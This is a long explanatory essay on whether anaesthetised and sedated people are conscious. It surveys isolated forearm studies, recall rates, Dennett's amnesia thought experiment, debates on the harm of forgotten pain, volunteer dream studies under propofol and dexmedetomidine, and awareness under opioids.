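Strictly, a squeeze shows only that the patient's brain could use the words to control an action. In Chalmers's terms this is awareness, which doesn't by itself prove that she had an experience. People with blindsight seem to use information they don't experience, and perhaps a lightly anaesthetised brain could do the same with a simple command. But someone who understands a sentence and answers it is ordinarily having an experience, and it would be odd to doubt this only because the person has had propofol. It is even harder to take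 that doubt seriously when she squeezes twice to report pain.

Pandit points out that patients in these studies hardly ever wave their one free hand, as someone who woke to find a surgeon cutting her open surely would. They lie still until someone speaks to them, squeeze when told to, and lie still again. He has called this condition "dysanaesthesia".

They may be calm because they feel little and aren't in distress, or they may feel a good deal but find it hard, because of the drugs, to start an action without a prompt. Schwitzgebel suggested looking for borderline experience in cases where people can report something when prompted in some ways but not in others, and these patients come close to that pattern. But they might be borderline only in their ability to report, rather than in their experience.

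Patients who haven't had a relaxant behave in the opposite way. They often jerk or grimace when the surgeon cuts, but in two studies with 300 such patients in total, nobody moved to a spoken command, even though the anaesthesia was about as light as in many forearm studies. Pandit proposes an explanation:

- When a stimulus prompts a movement, lower parts of the nervous system send the order to the muscles and a copy of the order to the cortex. The cortex compares this "efference copy" with feedback from the limbs.
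- If the movement happened as ordered, the cortex has nothing to do. If it didn't, the mismatch rouses the cortex.
- An unparalysed patient under light anaesthesia flinches, the feedback matches, and she stays asleep.
- A fully paralysed patient can't flinch, so the mismatch continues and may wake her.
- A patient with one working forearm is paralysed nearly everywhere, so her cortex is roused enough to follow a command, but the successful squeeze keeps it from being roused further.

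If this is right, the relaxant helps produce the wakefulness that the technique detects, and we shouldn't apply the forearm rates to patients who haven't had a relaxant. However, Pandit admits that he fitted the theory to known results and that it makes no testable prediction. He also grants that preparation could explain part of the pattern, since researchers usually tell forearm patients in advance that they will hear commands.

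Pandit thinks that if a patient moves neither spontaneously nor in response to repeated commands, her doctors can safely regard her as adequately anaesthetised. Linassi and colleagues are more cautious, because a patient may hear the instruction but have a forearm too weak to obey it. The technique also detects only connected consciousness. In one of their studies, none of 13 women given ketamine for a caesarean section responded. Since people often have vivid dreams under ketamine, some of these women may have been having experiences, though not of the operating theatre.

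### How many patients remember

Almost none of the patients who respond during surgery remember any of it. Sanders and colleagues questioned 253 of their patients after surgery, and none recalled anything from the operation. None of Lennertz's patients remembered the commands, though one clearly recalled the surgery.

Recall was more common in the older trials. Across the groups in Linassi's table that were asked about recall, 203 of 485 patients responded and 30 later remembered something. Five of those 30 were in the trial in which nobody responded. Its title includes the phrase "absence of memory", so the table may contain a mistake. Even if all 30 had responded, about 85 per cent of the responders would have remembered nothing.

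Outside these studies, doctors usually learn that a patient was awake only if she remembers it and says so. Estimates of how often this happens depend heavily on how researchers collect patients' reports. The largest investigation, the Fifth National Audit Project (NAP5) in the UK and Ireland, collected reports that patients had made without being asked. Other researchers ask every patient a fixed set of questions named after the anaesthetist D. D. Brice, including what she last remembers before going to sleep, what she first remembers on waking, and whether she remembers anything in between. The review *Preventive strategies for reducing intraoperative awareness* gives typical rates for both methods. The table compares them with the forearm results.

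| Method | Patients | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous reports (NAP5) | All general anaesthetics | 1 in 19,600 |
| Spontaneous reports (NAP5) | Given a muscle relaxant | 1 in 8,000 |
| Brice interview | General anaesthetics | About 1 in 1,000, or higher |
| Isolated forearm (Sanders) | Adults, after intubation | 1 in 22 |
| Isolated forearm (Lennertz) | Aged 18 to 40, after intubation | 1 in 9 |

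To report an episode of awareness without being asked, a patient has to remember it, realise that it wasn't a dream or part of waking up, and decide to tell someone. She may keep quiet because she is embarrassed, or because she remembers only a harmless scrap of conversation. Asking her directly in an interview avoids some of these obstacles, but it can also lead to mistakes, since a patient who is trying to be helpful might take a memory of the recovery room for one of the operation.

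*Detection method of intraoperative awareness* tested whether the questions patients are asked affect how many report awareness, by assigning patients at random to different questions. Among those asked the Brice questions, 0.6 per cent reported awareness in the first interview and 0.4 per cent did so a day later. None of those asked only whether they were satisfied with their anaesthetic reported it. The samples were small for such a rare event, but an earlier comparison also found a higher rate with the Brice questions, 0.1 per cent compared with 0.02 per cent for the questions hospitals ask for quality control.

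The gap between the response and recall rates in the table is far too large for differences between the studies to explain all of it, but their ratio, which is in the hundreds, is not a reliable estimate of how many episodes patients forget for each one they report. The forearm studies looked at the moments after intubation, when the patient has just had a very strong stimulus and the first dose may be wearing off. The recall figures cover whole operations and include many patients who had no relaxant.

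### Forgotten, or never felt

Wittgenstein noticed this problem long before anyone investigated it with a cuff. In a remark from *Zettel*, quoted in the LessWrong forum post *Inverse p-zombies*, he writes that most people say one feels nothing under anaesthetic, but some say, "It could be ..."

A patient who felt the operation but has completely forgotten it will sincerely give the same report as one who felt nothing. Asking more carefully, or a week later, won't reveal which of them felt it.

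We can put this in numbers. Let p be the chance, before anyone asks her, that a patient felt something, and m the chance that she would remember it if she had. If she then says she remembers nothing, and we ignore false memories, the chance that she felt something is:

p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)]

The more often people remember what they feel under anaesthesia, the stronger her answer is as evidence that she felt nothing, ranging from no evidence when m is 0 to proof when m is 1. The forearm studies suggest that m is close to 0 for brief episodes. None of Lennertz's 37 responders remembered the commands, so the true rate of remembering is probably below about 8 per cent. If m is 8 per cent and p is 10 per cent, "I don't remember anything" lowers the chance that she felt something from 10 per cent to 9.3 per cent. People may remember an incision better than a request to squeeze, in which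 case her answer would be stronger evidence.

Anaesthetics can impair memory without knocking people out, so it isn't far-fetched that patients could have experiences during surgery and forget them. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* describes mice that lack one type of receptor for the inhibitory signal GABA. The anaesthetic etomidate sedated these mice about as much as ordinary ones but didn't impair their memory, so it must normally cause amnesia partly through a different mechanism from sedation. In a study of 25 volunteers, a dose of propofol too low to stop them responding weakened communication between the hippocampus and another brain region, and this weakening was associated with poorer memory later.

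Some information from surgery does affect patients' later performance, even though they don't recall it. A patient might, for instance, complete a word stem with a word she heard during the operation. According to the same review, researchers have looked for this effect, called implicit memory, in 119 groups of patients and found it in 43. But this doesn't show what the patients felt, because words can influence people who never consciously heard them.

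### Paralysis plus amnesia

Daniel Dennett turned the problem into a thought experiment in "Why You Can't Make a Computer That Feels Pain" (1978). Curare paralyses patients but does nothing for pain. Dennett recounts that doctors in the 1940s briefly took it for an anaesthetic because patients lay still during surgery. Afterwards the patients complained that they had felt everything. Suppose the doctors had added a second drug that left the experience alone but stopped patients from remembering it. The patients would have lain still and woken up without complaint. How do we know that ordinary general anaesthetics don't work this way?

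One anaesthetic in Linassi's review came close to the case Dennett imagined. In a 1993 trial, women having major gynaecological surgery received midazolam, which interferes with memory, and alfentanil, an opioid painkiller. Obstetricians had long before used a similar combination of morphine and the amnesic drug scopolamine. Twenty-three of the 32 women in the trial responded during surgery, and only three remembered anything. The trial's report described the result as "general amnesia" rather than "general anaesthesia". The women were better off than Dennett's patient, since the opioid presumably relieved much of their pain, but without the cuff nobody would have known that they could hear.

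In 2008 George Mashour and Eric LaRock called patients like these "inverse zombies". An inverse zombie has experience but acts in every way as if it had none, the reverse of a philosopher's zombie, which acts as if it were conscious but has no experience. Mashour and LaRock argue that nobody has ever met a zombie, but that paralysed patients who are awake during surgery approximate inverse zombies. Assuming 30 million general anaesthetics a year in the United States and an awareness rate of 0.15 per cent, they estimate 45,000 cases a year.

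They think these patients refute behaviourism, the view that having a feeling is just a matter of how one responds. A behaviourist could answer that feelings are dispositions, and that the paralysed patient would scream if her muscles worked. The isolated forearm supports that answer to some extent, because its muscles still work and she uses them. However, a disposition to squeeze when asked is very different from a disposition to scream.

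Readers of *Inverse p-zombies* objected that the patients aren't true opposites of zombies. A philosopher's zombie would match a conscious person atom for atom, so its exact opposite would be something like a conscious rock. An awake patient's brain differs from an unconscious patient's, and a good enough instrument could find the difference. Mashour and LaRock would mostly agree, because they say inverse zombies present a practical problem of detection, whereas ordinary zombies raise the hard problem of consciousness.

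The best reply to Dennett is that we needn't rely on what patients say afterwards. A patient who squeezes on command is responding during the operation, and she has to remember the command for only a second or two. If she later remembers nothing, the sensible conclusion is that she has forgotten, as it would be if she had been talking. Tunstall once kept a paralysed woman largely awake throughout a caesarean section and "conversed" with her through her hand, which Pandit says would not now be considered ethical. If she had later forgotten the conversation, nobody would say that she had been unconscious during it.

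This reply helps only with the patients who respond. A patient who doesn't squeeze when asked may have felt nothing, or she may have been dreaming, too weak to move, or in pain but unable to understand the request. Signs of stress, such as a racing heart, provide some further evidence. Half of Sanders's responders showed them, against 2.4 per cent of the other patients. But the other half of the responders didn't, and a heart can race without any experience. Brain monitors also miss some responders, and questioning people the moment they wake leaves them less time to forget, but still some.

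So Dennett's hypothesis is true of some patients some of the time, and no result described here strictly rules it out for the rest. It becomes less plausible as the dose rises, because patients stop responding, as we would expect if the drug were removing experience. If the experience continued at those doses, the drug would have to remove understanding, movement and memory but leave the pain. This is possible, but nobody has given a reason to believe it.

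### Whether forgotten awareness harms the patient

People who remember being awake during surgery can suffer badly for years. Pandit reports that in NAP5 only patients who had received a muscle relaxant were psychologically traumatised, and that they found the paralysis more distressing than the pain. Patients in forearm studies don't seem to suffer this way, so does it matter that they were awake?

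The philosopher Walter Glannon argued in 2014 that pain during surgery can harm a patient even if she doesn't remember it. In his view, the harm depends on phenomenal consciousness, because pain harms a patient by hurting, and it hurts only if she feels it. Much of the suffering that pain causes comes from dreading more of it or reliving it later, and both depend on memory. Without memory, the harm is limited to the time when she felt the pain.

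Levy (2014), in *The harm of intraoperative awareness*, replied that access consciousness, roughly the availability of information for report, may matter more. His evidence includes pain asymbolia, a rare condition in which people say they feel pain but aren't bothered by it. Levy suggests that if pain can be felt without doing harm, the harm can't depend simply on how the pain feels. It may depend on whether the information reaches enough of the systems that make up the person's mind.

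Glannon (2014), in *Intraoperative awareness*, accepts that midazolam may have a similar calming effect on sedated patients, but he denies that this removes the feeling of pain. That seems right, but Levy can agree that asymbolic pain feels like something, because he claims that the feeling isn't what makes pain harmful. Glannon would do better to say that not minding a pain changes what the whole experience is like. Asymbolic pain would then be less unpleasant and therefore less harmful, as Glannon's own view predicts.

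The dispute between Glannon and Levy matters less for patients who squeeze. A woman who squeezes twice to say that she is in pain can both feel the pain and report it, so Glannon and Levy can agree that she is being harmed, unless the drug has made her indifferent to the pain. They would disagree about a patient who felt pain that never reached the systems for understanding and report, and the cuff can't detect such a patient. Glannon would say that the pain harmed her, while for Levy it might hardly matter.

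Neither view makes the harm depend on remembering it a day later, though many people feel that it does. In *Why philosophy is important to medical ethics*, Savulescu recalls a case invented by Derek Parfit. You wake up in hospital, and the doctors can't tell whether you had a long, agonising operation yesterday and were then given a drug to make you forget it, or are due to have the operation today. Parfit says you have reason to hope it was yesterday.

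Most of us would hope so, but the case shows only that we prefer our pain to be in the past. Savulescu asks whether past pain might still be bad for us even if we can't remember it. The evening before the operation, the pain is still to come, and few people would turn down an anaesthetic because the hospital had promised them an amnesic drug.

When Sanders surveyed the public, most people thought amnesia alone wasn't enough, but a surprisingly large minority thought being awake during surgery was acceptable if the patient didn't remember it. *Inverse p-zombies* questions whether the respondents understood what they were agreeing to. Medical practice is sometimes consistent with the minority view. *Ethics of Amnestics and Analgesics* points out that conscious sedation can cause amnesia without fully relieving pain.

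There is still a good case for amnesic drugs when the harm would come mainly from remembering. Glannon describes a woman who was awake for a biopsy and heard someone say that the tissue was cancerous. She was extremely upset, and the anaesthetist immediately gave her propofol to stop the memory from forming. The drug couldn't undo her shock, but afterwards she had no memory of learning her diagnosis that way. A patient who has just squeezed twice to signal pain also needs pain relief.

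## What sedated volunteers can do and what they report

Volunteers in a laboratory make better witnesses than surgical patients. Nobody is cutting them open, they have had no muscle relaxant, and researchers can hold the drug at one concentration for an hour if they want to. Some researchers raise the dose in steps and record what the volunteers can still do. Others wait until a volunteer stops responding, then wake him and ask what he was experiencing. ("Him" is often right, because several of these studies used radioactive tracers and recruited only men.)

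### Hearing speech without following it

In 2007 the neuroscientist Matt Davis and his colleagues played recordings to volunteers in a brain scanner at three stages: with no drug, on enough propofol to slow their conversation, and on enough to stop it, although a loud command could still rouse them. Some recordings were ordinary sentences. Others were sentences containing ambiguous words, such as "bark", which a listener can interpret only from the rest of the sentence. The third kind was noise with the rhythm of speech but no words.

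The temporal lobes responded more to speech than to noise at all three stages. The brain also responded more to ambiguous sentences than to ordinary ones, which reflects the extra work of settling what a word means. This second difference had already disappeared under light sedation, and the volunteers were also worse at recognising the sentences afterwards.

So people seem to stop understanding speech at a lower dose than they stop perceiving its sounds. This looks like content gating, in which a state shuts out some kinds of content. But the evidence is indirect. When a volunteer's brain shows no response to ambiguity in a sentence, we still don't know how the sentence sounded to her, and a deeply sedated person's brain might respond to speech without her hearing anything.

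Ordinary sleep has a similar effect. *Diminished Auditory Responses during NREM Sleep Correlate with the Hierarchy of Language* reports that responses to sound in non-REM sleep weaken more at the later stages of language processing than at the earlier ones. It also reports some weakening in the auditory cortex itself, which Davis did not find.

### Missed clicks and missed discs

Purdon, Ching and colleagues (2013), in *Electroencephalogram signatures of loss and recovery of consciousness from propofol*, tested volunteers' responses to sounds every four seconds. According to *Machine learning of EEG spectra classifies unconsciousness during GABAergic anesthesia*, ten volunteers received propofol at target concentrations from 0 to 5 micrograms per millilitre, in steps of 1, with 14 minutes at each level. Their task was to press one button for a click and another for a word. One sound in five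 was a word, so they were played 42 words and 168 clicks at each concentration.

As the concentration rose, the volunteers stopped responding to clicks before they stopped responding to words. As it fell, their responses to words came back first.

This need not contradict Davis's result, even though words are more complicated than clicks, because a volunteer could press the right button without understanding the word. Purdon and colleagues describe the words as more salient, and a sleepy person may well hear a dull click and not bother to respond. Button presses can't show whether volunteers had stopped hearing the clicks or had just stopped making the effort to respond to them.

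A Swedish experiment asked people what they saw. Fontan, Lindgren and colleagues (2021), in *A reduced level of consciousness affects non-conscious processes*, compared a very low dose of propofol with a moderate one in 32 volunteers. They set the moderate dose separately for each person, raising it until she had trouble keeping her eyes open but could still hold a conversation. The volunteers then looked for a grey disc and rated how clearly they had seen it, on a three-step version of the Perceptual Awareness Scale. These are the ratings for discs that were easy to see:

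| Rating | Very low dose | Moderate dose |
|---|---|---|
| No experience | 2.2% | 4.6% |
| In between | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Clear | 97.5% | 94.7% |

Complete misses doubled, while ratings in the middle stayed below 1 per cent. We would expect many more middle ratings if sedation had made the discs look fainter. When the volunteers did see a disc clearly, they judged its position almost perfectly at both doses. So at this level propofol, much like the attentional blink, mostly made people miss things entirely rather than see them faintly. The volunteers could hardly keep their eyes open, so they may have missed some discs because their eyes were shut.

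In other trials, flashing patterns shown to one eye hid a disc shown to the other. Volunteers gave these discs a middle rating in 18.9 per cent of trials on the very low dose and 14.4 per cent on the moderate one. When there was no disc, the figures were 12.5 and 12.6 per cent. On the moderate dose, then, volunteers reported fewer glimpses of real discs but about as many when no disc was there, which suggests they hadn't simply become more reluctant to report a glimpse. However, the researchers kept adjusting the contrast of the hidden discs so that most would go unseen, which makes the size of the drop hard to interpret.

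Propofol also changed how visual areas responded to discs that people said they hadn't seen. If those reports were accurate, a sedative can change how the brain processes a stimulus without changing any experience of it, which is another reason for caution about Davis's result.

A sedated person can still understand and follow instructions after she has stopped pressing a button or responding in any other visible way. *Brain imaging reveals covert consciousness during behavioral unresponsiveness induced by propofol* describes five outwardly unresponsive volunteers whom researchers asked to perform mental imagery. One of them produced the brain activity that accompanies such imagery. This response resembles a hand squeeze in the isolated forearm technique, except that the volunteer had no muscle relaxant and still didn't move. We can't tell from one case in five how common this is.

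### Smooth averages and sudden changes

Graphs of sedation often show responses declining smoothly as the dose rises, but a group average can decline smoothly even if no individual's responses decline gradually.

Suppose there are two groups of ten volunteers, and each volunteer hears 100 commands at every concentration from 1.0 to 2.0 micrograms per millilitre, in steps of 0.1. In the first group, each volunteer goes from obeying every command to obeying none in a single step. The first volunteer stops at 1.1, the second at 1.2, and so on up to the tenth at 2.0. In the second group, every volunteer obeys all 100 commands at 1.0 and ten fewer at each step after that.

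| Concentration | Average in both groups | Scores if each person switches off | Scores if each person fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100 | All at 100 | All at 100 |
| 1.3 | 70 | Seven at 100, three at 0 | All at 70 |
| 1.5 | 50 | Five at 100, five at 0 | All at 50 |
| 1.8 | 20 | Two at 100, eight at 0 | All at 20 |
| 2.0 | 0 | All at 0 | All at 0 |

Because the averages are identical, only individual scores can distinguish the groups. Group results from brain monitors need the same caution. *Bispectral Analysis Measures Sedation and Memory* reports that half the volunteers were unconscious, judged by their responsiveness, at a reading of 67 on a monitor that scores brain activity from 0 to 100, and 95 per cent were unconscious at a reading of 50. The result at 67 doesn't mean that any one volunteer was half-conscious at that reading.

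Purdon's team tested volunteers often enough to follow each one individually. A talk on the research, *Electroencephalogram Signatures of Loss and Recovery of Consciousness During Propofol-Induced General Anesthesia*, describes the probability of a response as falling gradually. But a volunteer either presses the button or doesn't, so the researchers had to estimate the probability by fitting a statistical model to a long series of hits and misses. Models of this type usually assume that the probability changes gradually, so they tend to make a sudden stop look gradual too. Even if the true probability is 50 per cent, the volunteer could be responding to everything for a minute and then to nothing for a minute.

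Some brain recordings suggest more abrupt changes. *Granger Causality of the Electroencephalogram Reveals Abrupt Global Loss of Cortical Information* used data from 16 volunteers whose propofol concentration rose to 4 micrograms per millilitre over 48 minutes, in steps of only 0.2. It estimated the flow of information across the cortex from how well activity in one place predicted later activity in another. This flow collapsed suddenly around the time people stopped responding. But the volunteers did a word task only about once a minute, so the experiment couldn't show very precisely when they stopped responding.

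*Tensor decomposition reveals discrete cortical reorganization under graded propofol anesthesia* similarly reports, from 17 surgical patients, that the cortex reorganises in distinct stages. But it used recordings at only five doses, so a smooth change between one recording and the next is hard to rule out.

The best evidence on how individuals behave at a fixed dose comes from a study of 160 healthy men in Turku, Finland (Kantonen, Laaksonen and colleagues, 2023, *Decreased Thalamic Activity Is a Correlate for Disconnectedness during Anesthesia with Propofol*). Twenty received a placebo, and the rest received one of four anaesthetics at a concentration meant to make half of them unresponsive. Every two and a half minutes, they heard a recorded instruction to press two handles twice.

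On propofol, 21 of 40 men counted as responsive, 15 as unresponsive, and four were too changeable to classify. On dexmedetomidine the numbers were 13, 20 and seven. Differences in drug concentration explained little of the variation in responsiveness. The unresponsive men on propofol had slightly more of the drug in their blood, an average of 1.89 micrograms per millilitre against 1.65 for the responsive men, but the difference wasn't significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

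Kantonen and colleagues also scored each man on how much of the session he spent responding, giving most weight to the early minutes. The typical unresponsive man on propofol missed every command, while the typical responsive one scored 84 per cent. Responsiveness on propofol therefore looks more all-or-nothing than graded. But on dexmedetomidine, the typical man classed as responsive scored only 51 per cent. Some of these men may have alternated between responding and not responding, and others may have responded at first and then stopped, since responses generally declined during the session.

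So at a steady dose a person can change from responding to not responding, sometimes more than once. The yes-or-no test couldn't detect a weak response or what the men were experiencing when they didn't press.

### Waking people up to ask

More than a decade earlier, the Turku researchers Noreika, Jylhankangas and colleagues (*Consciousness lost and found*, 2011) gave volunteers dexmedetomidine, propofol, xenon or the inhaled anaesthetic sevoflurane until they stopped responding. The volunteers later recalled some experience in almost 60 per cent of sessions. With dexmedetomidine, they were more likely to report an experience when a brain monitor showed lighter sedation.

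People who are questioned after recovery may be describing the recovery. Radek, Kallionpää and colleagues (2018), in *Dreaming and awareness during dexmedetomidine- and propofol-induced unresponsiveness*, therefore tried to wake volunteers while the drug was still flowing:

1. They raised the dose in steps until the volunteer stopped responding.
2. They roused him, if they could, and interviewed him.
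3. If he became unresponsive again at the same dose, they repeated the procedure.
4. They raised the concentration by half, stopped the drug and interviewed him when he recovered.

Reports from interviews during the infusion did not differ in frequency or content from those after recovery. This is good evidence that the experiences didn't all come from the drug wearing off.

In *Subjective experiences during dexmedetomidine- or propofol-induced unresponsiveness and non-rapid eye movement sleep*, Valli, Radek and colleagues (2023) used much the same procedure with 39 men. Before each awakening, the men heard ten sentences, some ending in a sensible word and some in an absurd one, and had to squeeze a right or left handle to show which they had heard. The researchers counted a man as unresponsive only if he responded to none of the ten. They then called his name and nudged his shoulder to wake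 him.

After the infusion stopped, Kantonen and colleagues also interviewed the men who had become unresponsive. The table shows the share of interviews in which people reported experiences from the unresponsive period.

| Study | Interviews | All drugs | Dexmedetomidine | Propofol | Sevoflurane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radek and colleagues | 93 | 84% | 90% | 74% | – |
| Valli and colleagues | 76 | 70% | 67% | 73% | – |
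| Kantonen and colleagues | 40 | 60% | 83% (15 of 18) | 36% (4 of 11) | 45% (5 of 11) |

The low propofol figure in the last row comes from only 11 men, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 11 to 69 per cent. But rates also depend on the setting. Valli and colleagues cite studies in which 12 to 40 per cent of patients reported dreams after propofol sedation for medical procedures. In one of these, Cascella, Fusco and colleagues (2017), *Anesthetic dreaming, anesthesia awareness and patient satisfaction after deep sedation with propofol*, six of 51 breast surgery patients reported dreaming when they woke. In the small comparison of ketamine, propofol and xenon, nobody reported a dream after propofol.

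The figures also leave out everyone who was too deeply sedated to interview. In Valli's experiment, ten of the 39 men couldn't be roused from the first unresponsive period, and the unrousable men on propofol had nearly twice as much of the drug in their blood as the others. Kantonen's team could interview only 11 of the 30 unresponsive men on sevoflurane, and none of those on ketamine. Valli and colleagues compare the state they studied to moderate sedation, not surgical anaesthesia.

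### Dreams with a scanner in them

Valli and colleagues sorted what the men described into three categories. "Dreaming" covered experiences not directly related to the laboratory. "Memory incorporation" covered experiences featuring things the man knew about before he stopped responding, such as the scanner or the staff. "Awareness" meant perceiving something in the room that he couldn't have anticipated.

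Of the 53 reports with definite content, 33 included dreaming, 47 included memory incorporation (content drawn from the laboratory) and only three included awareness. About half the reports combined dreaming with laboratory content. One man, for example, reported that his girlfriend sat beside him on the scanner bed while they discussed their holiday plans. Another 20 reports had laboratory content but no dreaming. These are the easiest to doubt, because a man who lay in the scanner before and after the unresponsive period could easily mistake a memory from either time for an experience during that period. If we count only dreaming, the share of awakenings that produced a report falls from 70 to 43 per cent.

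The same men came back about 18 weeks later to sleep in the scanner after 30 hours awake. Using the same people matters because people differ in how readily they recall dreams. Nilsen and colleagues mention a ketamine study in which only those who often reported dreams at home reported them after ketamine.

Valli and colleagues woke the men 73 times from non-REM sleep, and the men reported definite content 64 per cent of the time, close to the figure for the drugs. The drug dreams were, if anything, richer. Twenty-one of 33 had a scene that developed over time, compared with nine of 24 dreams from sleep. Most of the dreams from sleep were isolated images or sounds. Eleven of the drug dreams included negative emotions, compared with one of the dreams from sleep.

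This comparison is not enough to conclude that sedation produces richer dreams than sleep does. The test used to compare richness didn't account for some men contributing several reports, and the sleepers were exhausted. The interviewers also questioned the sleepers immediately, whereas the sedated men usually had several minutes in which they could fill out their stories. And the comparison didn't include REM sleep, which is known for its vivid dreams. But there is no sign here that an unresponsive man on propofol has only faint experiences.

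### Whether to believe them

The men often changed their answers. As soon as one woke, the researchers asked whether he had had a dream, and he could say "yes", "no" or "not sure". The full interview followed a brain scan, usually about seven and a half minutes later. In 29 of the 76 cases, the two answers didn't match:

- Five men's answers went from "yes" to remembering no content, probably because they had forgotten it.
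- Nine went from "not sure" to describing a dream. Perhaps the details came back to them, or perhaps they had drifted off during the scan and dreamt then.
- Fifteen went from "no" to describing something about the laboratory. They may not have considered it a dream, or they may have experienced it after waking.

(These are counts of interviews, so the same man could be counted more than once.) Interviewing people immediately would remove some of these problems, but a man who has just woken with dexmedetomidine still in his blood may not be able to give an answer that anyone can interpret.

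The interview may also have encouraged reports about the laboratory, since it asked directly whether the men had experienced "anything related to this room or situation". Valli and colleagues point out that laboratory content was about as common in their earlier study, where interviews were immediate. This makes delay a less likely explanation, but it counts against leading questions only if the earlier interviewers asked less directly. Researchers could test for the effect of leading questions by asking about things that hadn't happened, such as music playing, and counting how many people said they remembered them.

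Radek's team ran a test similar to the running-water test for sleepers, playing emotional sounds while the volunteers were unresponsive. Nobody mentioned the sounds spontaneously. In a recognition test afterwards, people who had received dexmedetomidine picked out 42 per cent of them and those who had received propofol 15 per cent. Some of these answers could be guesses, but the difference between the drugs suggests that some sounds left a trace in memory, either because people heard and then forgot them or because they processed them without any experience. *Cerebral characterization of sensory gating in disconnected dreaming states during propofol anesthesia* describes a planned experiment that combines sounds with repeated awakenings in a scanner to find out where the brain blocks such sounds.

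The dreams themselves could be inventions. Cascella's six dreamers stuck to their reports for six months, but people can also be consistent about a false memory, and a seventh patient denied dreaming at first but said at every later interview that they had dreamt. *Bispectral Index Monitoring and Observer Rating Scale Correlate with Dreaming during Propofol* adds nonverbal evidence that patients who reported dreams after propofol had more pleasant expressions on waking than those who didn't. A pleasant dream would explain this, but so would a pleasant mood that made people readier to say they had dreamt.

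The hardest possibility to exclude is that the experience happened during the awakening. A dream might begin when someone calls the sleeper's name and end before he speaks. If so, we would expect people to report experiences about equally often whatever state they were in before. Valli and colleagues found roughly this pattern. The men reported definite content after 76 per cent of awakenings from the first unresponsive period and 71 per cent from the last, when the drug concentration had been one and a half times as high, and the rate didn't differ reliably between stages of sleep. But the rates would also be similar if these doses didn't reduce dreaming.

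One result counts slightly against the awakening explanation. Among men who reported something after the first period on propofol, those who had dreamt had more of the drug in their blood than those who hadn't, but the difference was small and one of many the researchers tested. The last period is also less informative than it looks, because the researchers stopped the drug before waking the men, who could have dreamt as it wore off.

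Some of the reports are probably mistaken, and those that mention only noises in the scanner room are the most doubtful. It is much less plausible that all the long, developing dreams occurred in the few seconds of waking up, particularly when people described them while still receiving the drug.

### The thalamus and the outside world

Kantonen and colleagues wanted to separate the brain changes that occur when someone loses awareness of their surroundings from the drug's other effects. They injected a radioactive form of sugar that gets trapped in active brain cells, so a scan taken after the drug had stopped would show how active each region had been during the session. Then they compared men who had responded with men on the same drug who hadn't.

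The main difference was in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that passes signals from the senses to the cortex. It was less active in the unresponsive men on propofol, dexmedetomidine or sevoflurane. In the propofol group, its activity correlated more strongly with the share of time a man spent unresponsive (−0.79) than with the drug concentration (−0.40). The ketamine group showed no such pattern.

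Much of the cortex was also less active than in the placebo group, even in men on those three drugs who were still pressing the handles. Evidently, people can hear a command and obey it despite a large fall in cortical activity.

This thalamic change distinguished men who were in touch with their surroundings from men who weren't, whether or not the latter were having experiences. Of the 40 unresponsive men whom the researchers could interview, 24 reported experiences, so it would be a mistake to call the change the brain's signature of unconsciousness.

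### Weakly conscious in which sense?

The button and handle experiments support the wakefulness reading. People become less responsive as the dose rises, though perhaps in jumps. Calling a volunteer "weakly conscious" because he has started missing commands describes something true and measurable.

Davis's experiment supports the contents reading, since lightly sedated people seem to take in speech but less of its meaning. The missed discs in Fontan's study also support it, although missing one disc in twenty hardly makes a volunteer weakly conscious. The awakening studies show that people can become less awake without becoming conscious of less. A man who is unresponsive and dreaming about a holiday with his girlfriend is less awake than he was earlier, when he was pressing a button for words and ignoring clicks, but he may well be conscious of more.

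None of the experiments measured an amount of consciousness, so any support for the amount reading has to come from a theory. On an atomist theory, a volunteer who can no longer follow a sentence has lost some basic experiences, but he may gain more of them in a dream half an hour later. So even if consciousness comes in amounts, we can't assume that more of a sedative means less consciousness.

Valli and colleagues use "grey zone" for a zone between connected and disconnected experience, where the room, memories and dreams get mixed up, so the term doesn't support the borderline reading. The man with his girlfriend on the scanner bed may be a borderline case of being connected to the laboratory, but he is definitely having an experience.

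Some men felt sure they had experienced something but could recall nothing about it, as in a white dream. Valli's team recorded seven such reports in 46 interviews after dexmedetomidine and none in 30 after propofol. These are the most likely borderline cases of consciousness, but forgetting would explain all seven, and if we believe the men, they clearly did experience something.

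## Morphine, and pain that is felt but matters less

Enough propofol stops people responding. Morphine usually doesn't, and a patient who has had enough of it to be comfortable can often still chat with her visitors. They may say afterwards that she was barely conscious. Morphine has three effects that could give them that impression:

- It relieves pain.
- It makes people drowsy and clouds their thinking, so that they lose the thread of a conversation or nod off in the middle of one.
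- It changes their mood, though not always for the better.

A woman with a broken hip who lies quietly after a morphine injection may be in less pain, half asleep or content, and she would look much the same in each case. Of these, only being half asleep is clearly a way of being less conscious, in the sense of being less awake.

### Awake on enormous doses

In the spinal cord, opioids reduce the release of substance P, a signalling chemical, from the nerve fibres that bring in pain signals, according to NYSORA's *Fentanyl, remifentanil, or morphine?*. They also activate pathways from the brainstem that let fewer of these signals reach the thalamus, according to *Brain-based measures of nociception during general anesthesia with remifentanil*. In the brain, opioid receptors are densest in frontal and limbic areas, which are important for emotion and motivation.

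Opioids mostly weaken pain signals and change how the brain reacts to them, whereas propofol strengthens inhibition throughout the brain. This is probably why opioids don't reliably make people unconscious. Doctors can't normally fix this by giving a bigger dose, because the patient would stop breathing.

With a ventilator breathing for the patient, some anaesthetists used to rely on huge doses of fentanyl, an opioid far more potent than morphine, for heart surgery. One team tried the isolated forearm technique on ten such patients, who had already had morphine and scopolamine. Eight responded to commands after 25 micrograms of fentanyl per kilogram of body weight, and six still responded after 100. For a 60-kilogram patient, the larger dose is 6 milligrams, sixty times an ordinary injection of 0.1 milligrams.

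Patients who wake during surgery on opioids are often not in pain. *Unwanted wakefulness during general anesthesia* (Daunderer and Schwender, 2004) reports that painless wakefulness is most common with opioids, nitrous oxide and benzodiazepines (the drug family that includes midazolam), alone or in combination. In one case, a 51-year-old woman had heart surgery under the opioid sufentanil, with some midazolam and a little inhaled anaesthetic. She later recalled specific events and conversations in the operating room, which the staff confirmed. She said she had felt no pain, anxiety or distress.

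Long-term use makes opioids even less reliable because the body gets used to them. Kato, Nakagawa and colleagues (2001) describe a 31-year-old woman who was aware during a hip operation even though she was taking 960 milligrams of morphine a day for cancer pain.

The anaesthetist Carl Hug therefore recommends giving a hypnotic drug to make the patient unconscious and adding an opioid to control the body's reactions to surgery. In his letter *Propofol Requirements versus Stimulus Intensity*, he says that making patients forget isn't enough, because patients who agree to general anaesthesia have been promised more.

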